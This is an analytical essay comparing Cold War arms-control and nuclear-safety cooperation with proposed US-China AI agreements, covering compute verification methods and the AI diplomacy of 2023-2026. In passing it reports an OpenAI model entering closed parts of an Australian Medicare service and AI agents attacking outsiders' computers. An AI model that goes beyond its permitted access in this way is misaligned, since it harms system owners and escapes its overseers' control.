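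The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Americans needed about half a day to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. Neither government could gain by cheating on a communications link, although either could use it to lie. They encrypted the messages with a commercial Norwegian machine, and each side supplied its own secret key tapes, so neither had to reveal its best codes. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, they used the hotline to explain what their fleets in the Mediterranean were doing.

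In 1958 a Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967. Each country was safer if the other helped, because an outbreak anywhere could spread. But the Soviet military was developing smallpox as a weapon during the same years, and eradication made that weapon more dangerous because countries then stopped vaccinating. The cooperation evidently didn't build enough trust, or change Soviet aims enough, to stop the weapons program.

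The 1972 agreements limited the number of missile launchers and strictly limited defenses against missiles. Both were large enough for satellites to count, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers and defenses from them. In 1983 the United States spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the agreements prohibited. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Because the agreements capped launchers but not warheads, both sides put several warheads on each missile, and the number of warheads rose by thousands.

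The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people and developed diseases such as plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

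President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969. Because this restraint did not depend on Soviet compliance, the Soviet Union could cheat without losing it. Some Soviet officials also believed the Americans were cheating. Inspections might have corrected this mistake, but they would have been difficult because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons.

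The 1987 treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each side's inspectors watching the other. American inspectors also lived outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray part of a missile in its container. The image was detailed enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the whole design.

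Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspections alone don't explain the treaty's early success or its collapse. They were possible partly because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, and relations had become much worse by 2014. Still, the Biological Weapons Convention shows how much a determined government can hide when nobody has the right to inspect.

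### Sharing nuclear safety technology

States have sometimes gone beyond arms limits and helped a rival make its weapons safer. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies when they do this. The United States had reason to help the Soviet Union, since a stolen or accidentally launched Soviet warhead could have killed millions of Americans. But safer weapons can be more useful in war, and explaining a safety device can reveal how a bomb works.

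In the early 1960s, American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, and Americans also discussed it with Soviet experts. The early locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers didn't need American blueprints once they understood the principle, so the United States could share the principle and keep the rest secret.

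Ding argues that more complicated technologies are harder to share because a description isn't enough. The people who built the system have to work with its users, pass on practical knowledge and adapt the system to weapons that both sides want to keep secret. This requires some trust between the two groups of experts, even if their governments remain suspicious.

American and Russian weapons scientists developed that trust in the 1990s. The directors of their main laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, and American scientists then helped Russian ones improve locks, fences, sensors and records at sites that stored bomb material. The United States also supplied armored blankets and better railcars for moving warheads. The collapse of the Soviet Union had made theft an urgent danger, and Russia's government needed the money. Those conditions were unusually favorable to cooperation, so the case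 is weaker evidence of how two confident rivals would act.

American cooperation with China went less far. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, took part in it. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he recounts that scientific ties resumed after the political opening of the early 1970s and later extended to nuclear science, power and safety. China was far behind and eager to learn, and American scientists were eager to resume the collaboration that the 1949 revolution had interrupted.

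In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated the methods at an institute near Beijing. But when Chinese specialists asked for help with warhead locks, the Clinton administration declined, fearing the exchange would reveal too much about American weapons. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratory program ended. Civilian cooperation recovered, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training center in Beijing.

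After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent tens of millions of dollars on equipment and training to protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons. It didn't share its advanced locks, and Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. Distrust on either side can therefore prevent a transfer. A Chinese AI company would have the same worry about safety software from an American laboratory, especially if the software had access to the company's best model.

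Civilian cooperation has critics too. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China built its nuclear industry in considerable part by systematically acquiring foreign technology, and that officials put expansion ahead of safety. If so, foreign help may have done more to increase the number of reactors than to improve how carefully China ran them. Critics of sharing AI safety research have a similar worry.

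Cooperation has lasted longest where experts exchange methods, not designs. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement on peaceful atomic energy in 1973, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, dozens of countries agreed within five months on a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, has helped run unofficial talks on nuclear security between American and Chinese experts since 2018, including when official channels were closed. In Beijing, it has also discussed "fail-safe reviews," in which each country examines the safety of its own weapons. Countries can compare how they carry out these reviews without revealing the weaknesses they find.

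### Which AI agreements resemble the successes

The durable agreements mostly covered a narrow subject, gave both sides something they wanted, and either needed no checking or allowed checks that protected secrets. None of them required the Soviet Union to become a democracy. Proposed agreements on AI differ greatly by these standards:

- **Warnings about accidents** are like the hotline. A government could lie or stay silent, but it would gain little from agreeing to the channel and then not using it.
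- **Published safety methods** are like the early nuclear locks. American researchers can explain how to test whether an AI agent obeys a shutdown command, and Chinese developers can try it on their own models.
- **Joint work on safeguards for the best models** is more like modern warhead security. It needs close contact between experts and would reveal much more.
- **A cap on large training runs** is like the missile limits, because large data centers are hard to hide. Like those limits, it might push both sides into whatever the cap leaves out.
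- **A ban on developing AI cyberweapons** is uncomfortably close to the Biological Weapons Convention. A small team could break it with ordinary computers, and research on defense looks much the same as research on attack.

The comparison with missiles has limits. The superpowers already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other, so a small violation changed little. If a few months of secret AI development could produce a decisive lead, cheating would be far more tempting and discovery might come too late. Even perfect verification wouldn't solve the commitment problem that arises when power shifts quickly.

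### How good the checks have to be

Checks only have to make cheating a worse bet than compliance, so they can miss some violations. How good they must be depends on how much the cheater fears losing. We can extend the race model of Armstrong and colleagues to estimate this. As before, *D* is the lead and *e* is enmity. Suppose both sides agree to take full precautions, and inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a cheating runner-up before it wins. If they catch it, the agreement ends and both sides return to the race.

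1. If the runner-up complies, the leader wins safely, which is worth 1 − *e* to the runner-up.
2. If it cheats and nobody notices, it cuts its precautions just enough to win, which is worth about 1 − *D*.
3. If inspectors catch it, it gets what the ordinary race is worth to the loser, (1 − *e*)*D*/*e*.
4. Cheating is therefore worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *D*) + *q*(1 − *e*)*D*/*e*. This is less than 1 − *e* whenever *q* is greater than *e*.

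So the required chance of catching a cheat equals the runner-up's enmity, as long as enmity is larger than the lead. With an enmity of 0.5, inspectors have to succeed a little more than half the time. At 0.9, they have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time, and at 1, no imperfect inspection is enough.

An extra penalty for cheating, such as the loss of trade, would lower these figures. Slow inspections would raise them, since a cheat must be caught before it wins. The calculation also leaves out mistaken accusations by inspectors, which could destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping if they happened often. But it does show why a government that sees defeat as a catastrophe demands verification that its critics consider impossibly strict.

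### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that nobody can yet define "dangerous AI" well enough to ban it directly. It therefore proposes checking whether chips are taking part in a large training run, which is easier. Inspectors would first exclude personal computers and others that are too weak or too few to matter, then concentrate on the rest.

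Training a frontier model takes a great many chips. A data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. It also needs large cooling equipment and a strong grid connection, which satellites and public records can help find. A center with 1,000 of these chips needs about 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Export records and chip factories' production figures can help inspectors estimate how many chips are missing from the declared total, but smuggling makes those records less reliable.

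Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how states could check projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts. Inspectors would have to confirm that the work a company declares is what its chips really did, and also that it has no undeclared projects, either in known data centers or in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six methods:

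| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A record of what each chip ran | The chip's maker might have built in a secret flaw |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | The devices and the analysis need more development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Operators may be able to fake the declared work |
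| Whistleblowers | Violations of any kind | Everyone involved may stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People may lie well |
| National spying | Violations of any kind | A state may be unable to show others its evidence |

Whistleblower programs are nearly ready to use, and interviews need little new technology. A government could probably get around the technical methods today. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet and nobody has tested them against a determined government.

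Inspectors can compare a data center's power use with the company's records of what its chips did. Suppose the data center runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 1 million chip-days. If the records account for only 950,000, the missing 50,000 are enough to run 500 chips for the whole period. That might be too few for a frontier model, but inspectors would want an explanation.

Inspectors could also repeat small parts of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. If 1 percent of the recorded steps were false and inspectors repeated 300 steps chosen at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false step. If only 0.1 percent were false, the chance would fall to 26 percent. Real checks would be harder because the same calculation can give slightly different results on AI chips, and a company might design its data to make a false record look right.

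Inspectors wouldn't need to take the model home. A small, sealed group of computers that both countries had examined could do the comparison and report only whether the records matched. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk worked on the same principle. But sealed computers are much more complicated, and each government would have to believe that the other hadn't tampered with them.

Several imperfect methods of detecting violations can be reliable in combination. If each of the six methods had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and they were independent, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. In China, they might not be independent, since a government that can deceive inspectors about a data center can probably also frighten the people who work there into silence. Methods that depend on machines are therefore more valuable in China, and whistleblowers more valuable in the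 United States.

Stricter agreements would give inspectors more power. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires continuous checks at declared groups of chips. Companies could keep running existing chatbots, but inspectors could limit how fast chips communicate, because training a large model usually needs faster connections than answering users does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. A power to switch off a rival's chips goes far beyond anything in the missile treaties, and a government would worry about a rival using it in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods of enforcement as well as verification.

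### What inspectors could not check

Inspectors can count operations on chips much more easily than they can judge what a model is for. A training run for medical research may look almost the same as one for cyberattacks. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect proof that a company stayed below a computing limit or passed a test wouldn't show that the limit or test prevented the danger.

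A fixed limit would also become weaker as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needed 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years and about 1,100 in four. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller data centers, or the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit. AI that helps design its successors could make the computing power needed fall even faster.

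Copies of finished models are even harder to control. Someone can carry a model's parameters on a few portable drives, and no inspector can prove that a secret copy doesn't exist. Fine-tuning an open-weight model for a harmful purpose can take very little computing power. An agreement could cover how developers train and test a model before publishing it, but not what everyone does with it afterward.

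Inspection can also do harm by exposing trade secrets, showing a rival which buildings to attack, or giving the inspecting body too much power over who may use AI. Baker and colleagues would exempt small projects for this reason. China also has grounds to distrust security features inside American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had "backdoors" that would let outsiders track or disable it, and Nvidia denied that it did. Many Chinese data centers now use Huawei chips, which American inspectors would distrust just as much.

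Using separate devices that both countries had designed and examined would avoid relying on either country's chipmakers, and some of these devices could be added to existing data centers. The two governments could begin with one data center each, running only published models so there would be no secrets to steal. Each could then invite the other's engineers to try to cheat the system, long before an agreement depended on it.

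## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2023

So far, Washington and Beijing have agreed to very little on AI that an inspector could check. They have joined broad declarations, made one specific promise about nuclear weapons, and agreed to hold regular talks and warn each other about accidents. Most of this is talking and warning, the easiest level of cooperation.

### From Bletchley to Lima

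Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had urged the government to withdraw China's invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. China attended and joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories promised to keep talking and to support research, but they accepted no limits. On the second day, the United States and its partners met without China and agreed with leading companies on plans to test new models before release.

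Two weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The first talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

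In 2024, the United States and China each supported the other's nonbinding resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. The American resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and the Chinese one called for helping poorer countries develop AI.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their own accounts of the meeting. It belongs on the third level because it sets a limit. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader blueprint for military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported in Seoul.

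The promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control required little change from either side. The United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, and China had shown no sign of wanting a machine to make the decision. The promise still allows AI to detect incoming missiles or advise a president, and neither government can inspect the other's command system. But it is the two countries' clearest shared rule on military AI.

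### Rival plans in 2025

Relations over AI worsened after Trump returned to office. In February 2025, China joined about 60 countries in signing a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance argued there that excessive regulation would hold the industry back. He also warned other countries against depending on technology from authoritarian regimes, one of the clearest cases of an American leader giving values as a reason for a position on AI.

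The two governments published rival AI plans three days apart in July 2025. In its plan, the Trump administration told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

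China described the new world organization mainly as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, not as a body that could overrule a government, so it would probably do more on the first two levels than on the fourth, joint governance. Washington did not join, and China kept looking for partners elsewhere. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at the same annual conference in July 2026.

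### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened official talks on AI, though this was easy to miss in the first statements. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology. Four days after the visit ended, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said so.

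Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and concluded that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) based this relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By November, the Chinese version was "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In Chinese diplomacy, "respect" usually includes respect for each other's political system, so Beijing had added its position on political values to Washington's trade language.

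Washington also relaxed its export controls that month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan* says Reuters reported shortly after the summit that Washington had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten major Chinese buyers.

Observers disagreed about how much the new talks would achieve. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) said the meeting had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure about the new channels. Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

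### The September agreement

Trade officials negotiated much of the next agreement. On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and more openness between the two countries. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in one sentence and did not mention the proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of these talks and that Beijing did not immediately accept the proposal.

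Xi arrived in Washington that week. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), the official Chinese account of the White House talks, reported Xi as saying that the two countries compete over AI but can cooperate even more, and that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He wanted the dialogue to cover AI's risks and benefits and to help prevent misuse. According to the same account, Trump said AI concerned humanity's future and supported more cooperation.

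Trump sounded different in public. Earlier that day he had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Neither government's account of what the other's leader said is strong evidence of the other's policy.

On September 26, both governments announced the dialogue and a separate channel for incidents. Their texts agree closely on the substance. Both describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House added that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used "AI", and Beijing's account of the next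 summit used the Chinese term for "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's words.

### How a warning would work

Bessent gave the fullest description of the plan in a speech on November 10. The two sides expected to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Each government could also alert the other directly and promptly to a serious incident involving its own models.

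Exchanging test methods would move the dialogue to the second level of cooperation. The American side expected such an exchange, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the Chinese summary did not list testing or human authority over decisions as subjects.

A warning would have to pass through several stages, and the governments have described only part of the process:

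| Stage | What the two governments have said publicly |
|---|---|
| A company discovers that its model has caused an incident | Nothing about what the company must report |
| Its government decides whether to send a warning | Washington speaks of "serious" incidents, but neither side has set a threshold |
| The warning reaches the other government | It should arrive directly and quickly, but neither side has named an office to send or receive it |
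| The other government responds | Nothing |

The longest delay could come at the first stage, when a company has to recognize and report what its model did. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to a November report in Information Age. Australia is an American ally, and the incident was fairly minor. If the first stage takes three months, a fast line between Washington and Beijing will not help much.

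The trigger is also unclear for models that their developers no longer control. Suppose criminals modify a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack an American hospital. Bessent's phrase about a government's own models might cover this, but the Chinese government might learn of the attack after the Americans do. A warning from the American side would then be more useful, but nobody has said whether the channel provides for one.

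Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought cooperation could start with small exchanges of technical information that gave away no sensitive details. Wu reported that the Chinese statement gave few details about the planned memorandum on military crisis communications. The memorandum could overlap with the incident channel, so officials would need to decide in advance which one to use for an accident with a military AI system.

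By November 17, the governments had announced no date for the November round. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and perhaps the two sides counted their discussion there as that round. But by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session, a list of participants or a working channel. Officials could evidently set up a new body more quickly for tariff negotiations. The Board of Trade, which the presidents had discussed in Beijing in May, held its first meeting by video on November 13.

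### The Shenzhen meeting of November 19

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. After the meeting, the American side made two claims about AI.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, so they had at most agreed to look for a limit.

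Bessent made the more specific claim the next day, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments confirmed it, this would be a limit and go well beyond the Lima promise about nuclear weapons.

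Neither claim appears in the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), written for the state news agency. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and make sure AI always remains under human control. He does not mention military decisions or guardrails. The passage records Xi's position, not a joint conclusion. The only agreement in the account's closing summary is to write an action plan for the whole relationship. The White House does not appear to have published its own account, so the evidence for the military understanding is essentially one official's television interview.

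Bessent's claim could still be true. It fits Xi's remark about human control, and governments often leave private understandings out of their public accounts. But both governments published the promise they made in Lima, whereas China or a later American president could break the Shenzhen understanding and deny that it was ever made.

The scope is uncertain too. In the same interview, Bessent spoke first of "any" military decisions, then of "major military actions", and finally of launching a "major military operation". A ship's defenses that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would violate the first version but probably not the last. Being "involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole campaign that AI carries out. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed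 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The action plan would be an obvious place to write down a rule on military AI, if Beijing agrees that such a rule exists.

### Chip controls, copying and global rules

The two governments continued to compete over AI while they negotiated. On September 8, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice, Reuters reported in November.

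The copying dispute complicates cooperation on safety, because an American company that gave Chinese testers access to its model would worry that they were also collecting its answers to train a competing model. The two sides could still compare test methods on models that anyone can download.

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips. The measures also covered data centers outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. They reversed the direction Washington had taken in May, although they still allowed licensed sales of the H200.

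The Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug. In July 2024, China had suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue, by contrast, has so far continued despite disputes over chips and copying. One likely reason is that continuing it requires almost nothing of either side. There has not yet been a crisis over Taiwan during the dialogue, and neither government has had to give up something valuable for it.

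Washington was also careful to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026). Stan also reported that Xi called for more regional coordination on AI the day before the Shenzhen meeting. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the assembled Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

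Trump's positions are compatible if he wants a few understandings with Beijing and no international regulator. That would allow warnings, shared test methods and perhaps a rule on military decisions. It would rule out China's proposed world AI organization, and probably any limit that needed an international body to inspect data centers. The two governments could inspect each other's data centers directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles, but neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed this.

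### The reasons the two governments gave

If the rivalry were mainly a contest of values, officials should often give values as their reason for agreeing or refusing. In the autumn of 2026, they rarely did. The table lists eight public positions on AI from September to November and sorts their stated reasons:

| Position | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Washington proposes the incident channel | Common threats and more openness | Safety |
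| Beijing supports continuing the dialogue | Preventing misuse | Safety |
| Trump resists guardrails | Keeping the American edge | Power |
| Beijing criticizes chip controls | They hold back Chinese companies | Trade and power |
| Kratsios rejects global governance | Freedom from international control | Sovereignty |
| Bessent promotes the dialogue | Shared risks and misunderstandings | Safety |
| Xi calls for coordination in Shenzhen | Safety risks and human control | Safety |
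| Bessent defends the American lead | Protection from "dangerous" Chinese models | Power |

Officials gave safety as the reason four times, power or trade three times, and sovereignty once. They never cited democracy, human rights, socialism or the other country's form of government. Bessent's other statements that year fit this pattern. In June, he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

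This is a small sample, and choosing the statements takes some judgment. Officials are also more polite around summits, and a leader seeking a soybean deal has good reason not to mention Xinjiang. Fear of Chinese power may include fear of what the Communist Party would do with it. Bessent didn't explain why nothing else would matter, and many Americans who agree with him would say a Chinese victory would threaten their freedom.

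Timing provides somewhat better evidence. In July 2025 Washington had a plan to counter Chinese influence, and by September 2026 it had turned to a joint dialogue on AI. Neither country changed its form of government in that period, so a constant difference in values can't explain the shift by itself. Better candidates are the trade truce, China's power to withhold rare earths, and the incidents in which AI agents attacked outsiders' computers.

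Values may still limit how far cooperation can go. The United States tests models jointly with Britain but has only said it hopes to exchange methods with China. But the balance of power would produce the same difference, because Chinese companies threaten the American lead and British ones don't. Washington's refusal to accept global rules is also weak evidence for the values argument, since it has asked the whole G20, which includes many of its allies, not to govern AI. The best test would be whether Washington offered more to a democratic rival as close behind as China, but no such rival exists.
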